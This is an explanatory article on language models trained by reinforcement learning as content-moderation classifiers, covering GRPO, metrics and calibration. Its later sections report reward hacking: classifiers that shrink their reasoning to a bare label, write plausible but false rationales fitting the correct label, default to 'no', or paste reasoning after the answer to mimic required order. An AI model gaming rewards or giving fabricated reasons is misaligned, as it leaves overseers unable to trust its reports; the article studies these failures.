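# Reward hacking, shrinking reasoning and polarized confidence in classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

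## How a language model becomes a classifier through reinforcement learning

Content moderation means checking posts, images, accounts and chatbot conversations against written rules and acting on violations. Large platforms have for years split this work between human reviewers and machine-learning models. Language models now do a growing share of it because they can take the rules as part of their input. Bloomberg reported in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) that Meta would cut back its outside moderation contractors in favour of AI systems and had begun testing tools built on large language models.

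An RL-trained classifier is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to output a label, such as "violates the rules" or "does not", usually after a stretch of written reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a program or another model scores them, and training raises the probability of the outputs that scored well. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company began training Safety Reasoner, its internal moderation tool, with reinforcement learning on labelling tasks, rewarding the model for matching the correct judgments of human experts.

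### One case from input to action

Suppose someone types "How can I download Netflix shows without paying?" into a chatbot. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*, use this question to explain their guard model, which is a classifier that screens what users send to a chatbot and what the chatbot answers. Three things go into the classifier:

- an instruction: reason step by step, then answer "safe" or "unsafe";
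- the moderation rules, here a list of forbidden categories that includes copyright violations;
- the content, here the user's question.

The model first writes a reasoning trace, which might note that the user wants protected material without a licence and that the copyright category covers this. It then outputs the label "unsafe". Zheng and colleagues point out that older guard models label the same question safe because they were trained on a fixed list of categories that doesn't include copyright.

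The classifier also produces a score, which does not appear in its text. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The score is commonly the probability of the decision token, the one that states the label. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) let the model finish its reasoning and then append the opening of the answer field. They read off the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token and rescale them to sum to one. In the Netflix case, "unsafe" might get 0.93.

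A threshold turns this score into an action. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, write the rule as

$$\hat{y} = 1 \text{ if } P(\text{violation} \mid \text{input}) \ge \tau, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where the team picks $\tau$ on a validation set to meet some target, for instance a required precision. With $\tau = 0.9$ the question gets blocked. With $\tau = 0.95$ it goes through, even though the written label reads "unsafe". So the label in the text and the action of the system can come apart, and a team that works with thresholds depends on the score more than on the word.

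Liu and colleagues at Meta use inputs longer than a single question. Their example prompt contains an account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. It lists the rules as numbered steps, and the model has to return a small structured record with one field for each rule and one for the conclusion.

### Training on labels, with and without reasoning

The older way to make a classifier out of a language model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given labels or given example outputs. In the version that Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, use, the model sees the input $x$ and must put as much probability as possible on the correct label $c$. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

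$$L = -\log p(c \mid x).$$

If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51, and if it gives a probability of 0.95, the loss is 0.05. The training signal acts directly on the probability that is later used as the score.

The SFT models do not reason because their training datasets contain labels but no worked reasoning to imitate. For SFT to teach reasoning, a person or a stronger model must first write the reasoning traces.

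Reinforcement learning gets around this. The model writes its own traces, and the developers need only the reference labels to score the results. Yaldiz and colleagues use what amounts to a label-only reward:

$$r = 1 \text{ if the final label matches the reference label, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

In one round of training, the model receives a piece of content and produces several rollouts, each a complete sampled output with a reasoning trace and a label. Sampling is random, so the rollouts differ and some may end in the wrong label. A program checks each label. The update then raises the probability of every token in the rollouts that did better than the baseline and lowers it for every token in those that did worse.

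*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the algorithm most of these classifiers use, puts SFT and reinforcement learning into one formula. Both methods update the model by a weighted sum of directions, one for each token, that make the tokens more probable. In SFT the tokens come from the given examples and every weight is 1, while in reinforcement learning they come from the model's own rollouts and the weight depends on the reward. With a label-only reward, careful and sloppy sentences in the same rollout's trace get the same weight.

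Developers of moderation models rarely use the label-only reward alone. RSafe adds a reward for format, so a rollout gets the full reward only if it separates reasoning from answer as instructed and gives the right label. A rollout with the right format but the wrong label gets only the format reward. *Xuanwu* (2026), which presents an industrial moderation model for text and images, sums three equally weighted rewards for the label, the format and the correct reading of text inside images. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) runs SFT first and then reinforcement learning with rewards for accuracy, format and, on correctly solved cases, brevity. Only the label part of these rewards measures whether the moderation judgment is right.

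### The GRPO advantage

All of these systems train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the other rollouts for the same input. ("Policy" here is the reinforcement-learning word for the model in training and has nothing to do with moderation rules.) The quantity that sets the direction and size of the update is the advantage. For rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$,

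$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If six of eight rollouts for one post end in the correct label, the rewards are six ones and two zeros, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets a weight of $(1 - 0.75)/0.433 \approx +0.58$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.75)/0.433 \approx -1.73$. Every token in a rollout carries that rollout's weight in the update.

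*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) derives a simpler formula for rewards with only two values. If $n^+$ rollouts are correct and $n^-$ are wrong, each correct rollout has an advantage of $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$ and each wrong one has $-\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$. With six correct and two wrong, this gives $\sqrt{1/3}$ and $-\sqrt{3}$, the same figures as above. The advantages sum to zero over the group, since six times 0.58 equals two times 1.73 up to rounding. The rarer outcome therefore gets the larger weight per rollout, and a single correct rollout among sixteen would have an advantage of 3.87.

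These figures depend on a convention. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate varies with the way one computes the group's standard deviation. Dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ inside the square root, as many statistics packages do, turns +0.58 and −1.73 into +0.54 and −1.62. Zheng and colleagues leave the division out altogether in RSafe and only subtract the mean, which in the example would leave +0.25 and −0.75. (Whether to divide has consequences for the model's confidence, quite apart from the scale.)

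If all eight rollouts get the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the group adds nothing to the update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these silent groups. They are common in binary classification. If a model labels a given post correctly in 90% of its rollouts, and the rollouts are independent, the chance that all eight are correct is $0.9^8$, or about 43%. A post that the model always gets wrong also produces a silent group, so the hardest cases drop out of training along with the easiest. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the number of all-correct groups keeps growing during training, leaving fewer useful inputs in each batch. Its remedy is to sample more inputs than needed and discard those whose rollouts all get the same reward.

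Two further parts of GRPO limit how much the model changes. The update multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that produced the rollout. GRPO clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1 to limit how much a single batch can change the model. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution drifts away from that of a fixed reference model. *DeepSeekMath* sets the penalty's coefficient to 0.04 and *Xuanwu* sets it to 0.01, while Yaldiz and colleagues drop the penalty. The standard update also divides each rollout's contribution by the rollout's length, which affects the length of the traces.

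### Measuring labels, rankings and confidence

Four of the usual metrics need a fixed threshold. Accuracy is the share of cases that get the right label. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true violations, and recall is the share of true violations that the classifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low.

Accuracy is not very informative when violations are rare. If 10 of 1,000 posts are violations, a classifier that catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 10 harmless posts is 98.8% accurate, but a program that labels every post harmless is 99% accurate. The classifier's precision is 8 out of 18, or 44%, so more than half of the posts it flags are harmless.

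The remaining ranking metrics ask what happens as the threshold moves:

- **PRAUC** is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall over all thresholds. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of violations in the data.
- **R@P90** is the recall reached when the threshold is set so that 90% of flagged items are true violations.
- **TPR at 1% FPR** is the share of violations caught when at most 1% of harmless items are flagged. (TPR stands for true positive rate, which is recall, and FPR for false positive rate.)

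R@P90 and TPR at 1% FPR can differ widely because only R@P90 depends on how common violations are. In the example with 1,000 posts, the classifier meets the 1% FPR limit to within one post and has a recall of 80%, but its precision is far below 90%.

An example with ten invented posts, four of them violations, shows how accuracy and ranking quality can diverge. The scores from classifiers A and B differ on only one post.

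| Post | Truth | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmless | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 2 | violation | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 3 | violation | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 4 | violation | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | violation | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 6 | harmless | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 7 | harmless | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 8 | harmless | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 9 | harmless | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | harmless | 0.01 | 0.01 |

At a threshold of 0.5, both classifiers flag posts 1 to 4 and make the same two mistakes, so both have an accuracy of 80% and a precision, recall and F1 of 75%. They differ when a precision of 90% is required. B reaches it at a threshold of 0.9, where it flags three posts, all of them violations, so its R@P90 is 75%. A can't reach it at any threshold because it gives its highest score to a harmless post. As the threshold falls, A's precision goes from 0 to 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, then declines, so its R@P90 is zero.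 With six harmless posts, a 1% limit on the FPR allows no false alarms, so the same mistake reduces A's TPR at 1% FPR to zero, compared with 75% for B.

Something like this happens with real classifiers. Chegini and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to reason about safety before labelling. On average across nine test sets, the model caught 76.9% of the unsafe items at the default threshold and wrongly flagged 15.3% of the safe ones. With the threshold tightened until at most 1% of safe items were flagged, it caught 13.8% of the unsafe ones.

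Calibration is a different property again. It is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of cases in which the model is right: of all the labels given with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should be correct. Confidence here means the probability of the label actually given, so a post with a violation score of 0.04 gets the label "harmless" with a confidence of 0.96. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin:

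$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Classifier A has an average confidence of 97.4% and is right 80% of the time. With all ten predictions in one bin, its ECE is 17.4 points.

Dividing all of B's scores by ten changes its calibration but not its ranking. The order of the posts stays the same, and so do PRAUC, R@P90 and TPR at 1% FPR, since a threshold of 0.09 now separates the posts as 0.9 did before. But if the new scores are read as probabilities, B labels every post harmless with more than 90% confidence, although four of the ten are violations, and its one-bin ECE rises from 13.5 to about 36 points. Conversely, a classifier that gives every post a score of 0.4 labels all ten harmless with 60% confidence and is right in exactly 60% of cases. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but it can't rank the posts because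 they all have the same score.

In practice, too, classifiers with similar accuracy can differ in calibration. Yaldiz and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with SFT and with GRPO, and tested both versions on a public moderation dataset from OpenAI. Accuracy was nearly equal, at 88.1% after SFT and 88.8% after GRPO, but the ECE was 3.9 points after SFT and 10.7 after GRPO.

### The Meta study

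Liu and colleagues give the fullest industrial account of RL-trained moderation classifiers, in a paper Meta dated December 24, 2025. They train on three binary tasks drawn from production data, identified only as Task1, Task2 and Task3. Neither the data nor the rules are public, so outsiders cannot rerun the experiments. The paper also doesn't report the share of violations in each task. Precision depends on that share, so R@P90 scores are hard to compare across tasks.

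Liu and colleagues train three small open models from the Qwen family, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the last of which also takes images. They use GRPO with the KL coefficient set to zero. They say that removing the penalty gave consistently better results on their tasks because the model could explore more freely. They also normalise rewards over whole outputs instead of single tokens, which they credit with more stable training. Reinforcement learning starts from the base model in some runs and follows a round of SFT in others. They mostly report PRAUC, R@P90 and F1.

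The training sets for reinforcement learning are small, with 661 examples for Task1 and 200 for Task3 in the main comparison, because expert labels take a long time to produce. At Meta, the people who write the rules first label a few hundred examples themselves. They then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who go on to produce a few hundred labels a week, many of which need several rounds of correction. Getting from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months. A method that works with the first few hundred is therefore very useful to such a team, and Liu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on that amount often matched or beat SFT on tens of thousands of examples.

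They also report three faults in the classifiers that came out:

- **Reward hacking:** the models gained reward for correct labels without sound reasoning behind them.
- **Length collapse:** the reasoning traces shrank during training until little more than the label remained.
- **Bimodal scores:** the probabilities of the decision token clustered near 0 and near 1, with few in between, and wrong labels could carry the same extreme scores as right ones.

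The probability behind a label matters to a moderation team even when the label is correct, because moderation systems constantly use these scores. *Bandits for Online Calibration*, a workshop abstract from Meta, describes how the company combined many risk models into a single ranking score, used to flag content for human review, and calibrated the models so that the more reliable ones counted for more. The abstract adds that each model's reliability changes over time as the kinds of violation in circulation change.

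Confidence scores also determine which cases a classifier passes on. Yaldiz and colleagues say that low-confidence cases usually go to a larger model or a human. A classifier that gives its mistakes a confidence of 0.99 never passes them on. Cost is another reason to pass on only some cases. OpenAI's technical report *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that smaller and faster classifiers select the content that Safety Reasoner then assesses.

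A team also has to be able to move the threshold. Chegini and colleagues give the example of a safety classifier that wrongly flags 10% of harmless queries, which on a large service would block requests from millions of users. The team would naturally raise the threshold until the false alarms were tolerable. With scores like classifier A's, raising it from 0.5 to 0.94 changes nothing, and raising it further makes the classifier miss true violations before it clears the false alarm.

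## What a reward for the right label leaves unchecked

A label-only reward depends on one word of the output, the label. In a binary task, the label carries a single bit of information, and a classifier can get it right without applying the rules, for instance by reacting to a suspicious word in the input. The more easily the model could have earned a reward of 1 without applying the rules, the less that reward reveals about its reasoning trace.

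### Lucky guesses

Wang and colleagues write the chance of success on a problem as

$$p = p_r + (1 - p_r)\,p_g,$$

where $p_r$ is the probability that the model gets to the right answer by reasoning and $p_g$ is the probability that it hits the right answer when it doesn't. Suppose a classifier reasons soundly on 60% of cases and tosses a coin on the rest. Its average reward is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. Out of 100 outputs, 80 earn the reward and 20 of those 80 are lucky guesses, so a quarter of the outputs that training reinforces contain no sound reasoning. For a weaker model that reasons soundly on only 20% of cases, the average reward is 0.6, and two thirds of the rewarded outputs are guesses.

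The problem shrinks as the number of possible answers grows. The table below holds the share of sound reasoning at 60% and changes only the chance of a correct guess.

| Task | Chance of a correct guess | Average reward | Lucky guesses among rewarded outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary label | 50% | 0.80 | 25% |
| Multiple choice, four options | 25% | 0.70 | 14% |
| Mathematics problem, always answering "2" | 2.69% | 0.61 | 1.8% |

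The 2.69% comes from Wang and colleagues' count of the answers in MATH, a widely used collection of mathematics problems. About a quarter of the problems have a whole number between −10 and 10 as their answer, and on those problems a random pick from that range is right 4.76% of the time. Guessing almost never works when the answer is an algebraic expression. The usual reward for mathematics, like a label-only reward, does not depend on the reasoning, but a correct answer to a mathematics problem is much better evidence of sound reasoning than a correct label is.

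Code is even harder to get right by luck because a program has to pass several tests at once. Even if a function only has to return yes or no, one that answers at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten tests. Tests have limits as a training signal. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that many automatic checkers give feedback only on the final result, which is too sparse to improve the steps before it. But in code and mathematics, developers can add checks on the steps, since a compiler finds certain errors in a program and software can verify some steps of a derivation. Liu and colleagues at Meta observe that content moderation has no comparable "safety compiler" to audit a trace.

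In formal logic, a reward can depend on the reasoning as well as the label. *VeriLogic* (2026) trains models to judge statements true, false or unknown and to submit a proof. If a model correctly judges a statement true but its proof fails, it gets 1 for the judgment, 0 for the proof and 0 for consistency between the two. Even this method doesn't verify every sentence of the written reasoning. Moderation rules are written in ordinary language, so a model applying them has no such proof to submit.

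A label-only reward can still favour sound reasoning on average, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues. The paper scores the reasoning and the answer separately, but the reward depends only on the answer. For example, if 80% of a large group of rollouts from the coin-tossing classifier are correct, GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one −2. Rollouts with sound reasoning always get +0.5. Guesses get +0.5 half the time and −2 the other half, which averages −0.75. Over many groups, training makes sound reasoning more likely and guessing less likely, although it also reinforces individual lucky guesses.

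The calculation assumes that the guess is a coin toss. Suppose that instead of reasoning, the model follows a simple rule and flags every post that contains the word "free" and a link. This rule gives a post the same label in every rollout. When the label is right, the rule earns the same reward as careful reasoning, so it can earn less only on posts it mislabels. A training set of a few hundred examples may contain very few such posts.

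To test whether lucky guesses harm training, Wang and colleagues changed how GRPO weights correct rollouts. Their variant, SignBalance, gives every correct rollout the same weight however many others in its group are correct, so a rare lucky guess no longer counts for more than a common success. They used each method to train a 0.5-billion-parameter model on MATH. SignBalance scored higher on two multiple-choice tests, with 71.9% against GRPO's 65.6% on SAT-Math and 35.4% against 29.5% on AQuA. On MATH-500, which has open-ended answers, it scored three points lower. The results fit the idea that guesses mislead training, but the evidence is indirect. DAPO scored about as well on both multiple-choice tests without this change, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how much the models' reasoning improved.

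### Always answering "no"

When violations are rare, a model can ignore the post and still earn much more reward than it would by tossing a coin. If 5% of posts are violations, a classifier that always answers "no" earns an average label-only reward of 0.95. A classifier that reads every post carefully but gets 10% of them wrong earns 0.90, less than the one that catches no violations.

GRPO has trouble correcting this because it learns only from groups of rollouts that differ in reward. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are violations and the model answers "yes" in 1% of its rollouts regardless of the post. With eight rollouts per post, the chance of at least one "yes" is $1 - 0.99^8$, or 7.7%. GRPO would therefore get a learning signal from only about 4 of the 50 violations.

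The 950 harmless posts produce about 73 mixed groups. Nearly all mixed groups contain one "yes" and seven "no" answers. On a violation, the "yes" gets an advantage of +2.65 and each "no" gets −0.38. On a harmless post, the signs are reversed. Groups that push the model towards "no" therefore outnumber those that push it towards "yes" by 19 to 1, the same as the ratio of harmless posts to violations. The model can still avoid always answering "no" if it learns to say "yes" to violations without also saying it more often to harmless posts, but it has only about four groups per thousand posts to learn this from. Once the model answers "no" in every rollout, all advantages are zero and the average reward stays at 0.95.

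One precaution is to balance the training batches. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to classify long texts, including hospital discharge notes from which it predicted whether the patient would be readmitted. They built each training batch from examples whose rollouts disagreed and balanced it between the classes. In the example with 1,000 posts, this would make the 19-to-1 ratio even, though it can't help once no group gives a learning signal. *DISCO Balances the Scales* (2025) describes GRPO as vulnerable to imbalanced data, though it studies imbalance between subject areas, not between labels.

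In content moderation, this shortcut would lead to low recall for harmful content. Some RL-trained guard models do have low recall, but the starting model or the training data can also cause it.

### Errors in the traces at Meta

Liu and colleagues found that performance on their tasks soon hit a ceiling when the reward was for matching labels. They also measured two kinds of hallucination in the reasoning traces. An instruction hallucination is an invented or misread instruction, and a factuality hallucination is a claim that the content or the moderation rules don't support. They describe a model with few instruction hallucinations as having high faithfulness, but in other research on reasoning, "faithfulness" usually means that the trace reflects how the model got to its answer.

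Liu and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro, a large Google model, to check the traces for both kinds of error. They also checked factuality with the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model.

They compared two ways of training:

- **Reinforcement learning alone:** instruction hallucinations increased. Traces became unstructured, went off topic or broke the constraints in the prompt. Liu and colleagues put this down to the lack of worked demonstrations, without which the model never settled into a stable way of reasoning.
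- **SFT followed by reinforcement learning:** the traces kept an orderly structure, but factuality hallucinations became more frequent. The model wrote plausible reasons for the correct label that the content or the rules didn't bear out.

A false reason can receive the full reward. In an invented example, an account sells counterfeit watches through its posts, and the reference label is "violation". The model's trace also ends in "violation", but the reason given is that the biography links to a shop, which the rules forbid. The biography contains no link. Because the label is right, the rollout receives a reward of 1, and the update makes every token in it more likely, including those that describe the nonexistent link. SFT trains a model to write what looks like a good explanation, so its false claims may be harder for a reader to spot than those in the disorderly output of a model trained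 by reinforcement learning alone.

Liu and colleagues describe such traces as rationales written to fit the reference label, although the model doesn't see that label when it writes. Training makes the correct label more likely, and the text before it only has to lead to that label.

The measured rate of factual errors often fell during training, but Liu and colleagues warn against reading this as progress. Shorter traces contain fewer claims that could be wrong. If one claim in ten is false, a trace with ten claims contains one error on average and has a 65% chance ($1 - 0.9^{10}$) of containing at least one. At the same error rate per claim, a trace with two claims contains 0.2 errors on average and has a 19% chance of containing at least one. An output containing only the label has no factual errors because it contains no claims about the content. Errors per claim would be a fairer measure,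 as would a count of the relevant facts that the trace leaves out.

The Meta results are better evidence for the direction of these changes than for their size. Liu and colleagues plot the error rates over training steps but don't give the numbers in the text. They also say that instruction following often appears to improve during reinforcement learning, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that reinforcement learning alone severely damaged it. Both measurements also rely on models, whose mistakes affect the results.

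In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain what is hateful about a meme before labelling it. The explanations often failed to identify the right target or the rule that the meme violated, which led to wrong labels. GRPO with rewards for label and format did worse than SFT on labels alone. Mei and colleagues conclude that a binary reward is too weak to guide reasoning. They compare it to training human annotators with only yes-or-no labels, when in practice annotators learn from a detailed manual.

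### An answer before its reasons

A reasoning trace can also be fluent and accurate yet play no part in the decision. Jungo and Fischer (2025) saw this in *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models*, when they trained an 11-billion-parameter model to sort scanned documents into 16 classes, such as letter, invoice and budget. They used 1,600 training images and a two-part reward. The model earned 1.0 for the right class. For the format, it earned 0.5 for marking a reasoning section, 0.5 for marking an answer section and 0.5 for putting the reasoning first, and it lost points for superfluous sections.

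During training, the model began to write its answer before its reasoning. Language models write from left to right, so reasoning that follows the answer can't have helped to find it. A strict reward for putting the reasoning first didn't stop this. The model also wrote reasoning outside the marked section and sometimes copied it into that section after the answer.

Jungo and Fischer call this behaviour odd and don't identify a cause, but the size of the rewards may explain it. A correct answer followed by a reasoning section earns 2.0 out of 2.5, so putting them in the wrong order loses half as much reward as choosing the wrong class. If all eight rollouts for a document put the answer first, none earns the bonus for the right order. GRPO then has no correctly ordered example to reinforce, so the habit could persist even though the reward penalises it.

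The problem didn't appear when Jungo and Fischer trained on 1,000 images from only ten of the classes, so this reward doesn't always cause it. On test images like those in the full training set, the model that answered first reached 77.5%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained by SFT. They suspect that unstable training caused part of the gap.

### Whether this is reward hacking

Liu and colleagues call the shift to short, label-only outputs reward hacking, and the usual definitions allow this. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that reward hacking occurs when the specified reward inadvertently lets the model exploit unintended shortcuts. The developers of a reasoning classifier intend it to work through the rules, so going straight to the label is an unintended shortcut. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision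 for Explainable Detection* (2026), which deals with hateful and propagandistic memes, applies the term on the same grounds, because outputs grew rapidly shorter while the reward kept rising.

The case against calling shrinking reasoning "reward hacking" is that the model was rewarded only for correct labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when a fixed program checks the output against a known answer, there is no flawed reward model to hack. The only failure it leaves open is an output that passes the check without being correct, like a program that exploits weak tests. A correct moderation label doesn't fit this description. The developers asked for correct labels and got them, and if they also wanted sound reasons, the reward was incomplete. On this view, a model that stops writing reasons it doesn't need has become more efficient.

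This disagreement is partly about words, since both sides agree that the reward didn't depend on the reasoning. The practical question is whether the labels rest on a shortcut that will fail later. Shorter traces can't answer that, because a model may write short traces whether it has learned the task well or relies on a suspicious word. It can help to measure the classifier's accuracy on new data and to check whether the trace supports the label and whether the label depends on the trace.

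Accuracy on new data is the most direct test of the labels. If the classifier relies on a feature that happened to correlate with violations in the training set, its accuracy should drop on posts where that correlation doesn't hold. Tests on more posts from the same source may miss this because the correlation holds there too. A test set should therefore include recent posts, new kinds of violation or altered rules. Accuracy on violations should be reported separately, because a classifier that labels every post as allowed can still have high overall accuracy when violations are rare.

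Jungo and Fischer's results show that a model with poor reasoning habits can still label documents well. They tested the model that had learned to answer first on 1,002 more modern documents from other sources. It got 96.2% right, slightly more than the SFT model's 94.2%, although it had done worse on the older scans. In another test, they trained models on ten classes and tested them on the other six, with only those six as options. The RL-trained model got 78.7% right and the SFT model 43.2%, so the SFT model, which wrote no reasoning, was the one that had memorised its training classes. These results come from a single base model, and some of the modern documents may have been in its original training data, but they count against the assumption that a model with worthless traces must have learned worthless shortcuts.

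To test whether a trace supports its label, one can remove the label and ask a reader to infer it from the rest. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) automate a similar test in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They delete the answer from the trace and have a second model answer twice, once with the question and the trace and once with the trace alone. If the two answers match, the trace counts as sufficient. This works less well for binary labels, since two random guesses match half the time. For a moderation classifier, it would be better to compare the reader's answer with the classifier's label. Someone should also check the claims in the trace against the post, because invented evidence can support a label, as the link in the counterfeit example does.

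A reward for the right label also doesn't check whether the label depends on the trace. To measure this, Yu and colleagues cut the trace off after each token, force the model to answer at once, and compare the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full trace. If the probability hardly changes wherever they cut, the model had settled on its answer before it began to reason. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on each of 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks, rewarding only the final answer. The answer's dependence on the trace fell on 19 tasks, and the trace's sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both measures ended very low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well. On the others, training with reasoning did better by an average of 18 percentage points.

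Yu and colleagues favored tasks with several possible answers over binary ones, so the proportions may not carry over to moderation. Their results still show that rewarding only the answer can improve accuracy while the reasoning trace becomes irrelevant, though this varies by task.

Jungo and Fischer ran a simpler version of the test on the models they had trained on ten classes, making each model answer after an empty reasoning section. For the model trained by SFT and then reinforcement learning, accuracy on documents from those classes rose from 88.4% to 91.1%, so the reasoning had not improved its accuracy. For the model trained by reinforcement learning alone, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 75.9%. In roughly a third of cases, this model also stopped following the answer format, which made its answers hard to extract, so only part of the drop can be evidence that the reasoning had helped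 its judgment.

By these tests, the term "reward hacking" fits some of the cases better than others. It fits a classifier that always answers "no", which earns a high reward but fails at the only task moderators need it for. The document classifier that copied its reasoning in after the answer is also a fair example, because the developers had included a reward for reasoning first and the model produced only the appearance of it. It is less clear whether the term fits Meta's short traces. Liu and colleagues measured errors in the traces but not whether the labels depended on them, so the models may have harmlessly dropped text they didn't need. However, they also found that rewarding the quality of the reasoning improved the labels, which suggests that the models trained without such a reward had lost some accuracy along with their explanations.

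## Why the reasoning gets shorter during training

A label-only reward gives 1 for a correct label, regardless of how long the reasoning is. A model can therefore shorten its traces without losing reward, but this doesn't explain why it shortens them instead of lengthening them. Researchers have proposed several causes. Some follow from the formulas and others are supported by experiments, but the Meta study doesn't isolate any of them.

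### Where traces shrink and where they grow

In a run that Liu and colleagues at Meta call typical, the reasoning traces shrank steadily from about 250 words to fewer than 50. By the end, the model wrote a very brief or empty explanation followed by "True" or "False".

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in ordinary text classification eight months earlier, in *GenCLS++*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on tasks such as sorting news headlines by topic. In the runs with reasoning, an output earned one point for the right format and one for the right class. Trace length fluctuated during training and sometimes fell rapidly. They looked most closely at a task that seems to call for reasoning, comparing two versions of a sentence and naming the type of edit, and the written reasons gradually shrank there too. They mostly used Reinforce++, which doesn't need several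 rollouts for the same input, so the shrinkage is probably not specific to GRPO.

Reasoning can also get shorter on audio tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a model trained with plain GRPO to reason about audio. Its response length held steady briefly and then fell to nearly zero.

Reasoning traces often get longer when models are trained on mathematics. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without SFT first, and whose responses kept getting longer throughout training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, saw the same trend on a small scale when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and response length rose along with it. Meta's label matching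 uses the same kind of reward, but its traces got shorter.

In some older cases, outputs grew longer for a simpler reason. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) studied chat models trained against a learned reward model that tended to give longer answers higher scores, and training made the outputs much longer. A program that only compares labels does not give higher scores for length.

Whether responses shrink seems to depend heavily on the task. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models used at Meta, with the same algorithm on two sets of questions. On a mixed set about charts, diagrams, science and social science, response length collapsed. When they added mathematics problems with whole-number answers, length grew. They attribute the difference to the more complex reasoning the added problems require. But their length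 curve averages over all the questions, so responses to the original ones may still have shrunk.

### When thinking raises the reward

Reinforcement learning changes the length of traces in a consistent direction only if length is correlated with reward. Training makes long traces more likely if the longer rollouts for an input tend to earn more than the shorter ones, and less likely if they tend to earn less. Without a correlation, length can still drift, but the reward doesn't cause the drift.

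*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) develops this into a theory. "Model-free" means that the learner doesn't plan with an explicit model of how its surroundings respond. The paper divides an agent's actions into ordinary actions, which can earn reward, and thought actions, which earn none and change only the agent's internal state. For a moderation classifier, giving the label is the ordinary action and each token of the trace is a thought action.

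Let $v(s,\tau)$ be the expected reward for input $s$ when the agent has had the thoughts $\tau$ so far, and let $\tau'$ be its thoughts after one more step. Hanna and Corrado show that if the agent would otherwise act at once, a round of improvement can make it think first only if

$$\gamma\, v(s,\tau') > v(s,\tau).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards are worth a little less. If a classifier would be right 85% of the time with or without another sentence of reasoning, writing the sentence lowers its expected discounted reward because the reward comes later. If the sentence would raise its accuracy to 95%, writing it raises the expected discounted reward unless the discount is steep.

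The starting model matters because the extra sentence has to help before training has improved it. Hanna and Corrado tested this on arithmetic by asking 11 open models to add five four-digit numbers, once directly and once with the partial sums written into the prompt. The partial sums raised accuracy by at least 28 percentage points for every model, and from 5% to 96% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The experimenters supplied correct partial sums, so the gains may be larger than the models would get from their own steps.

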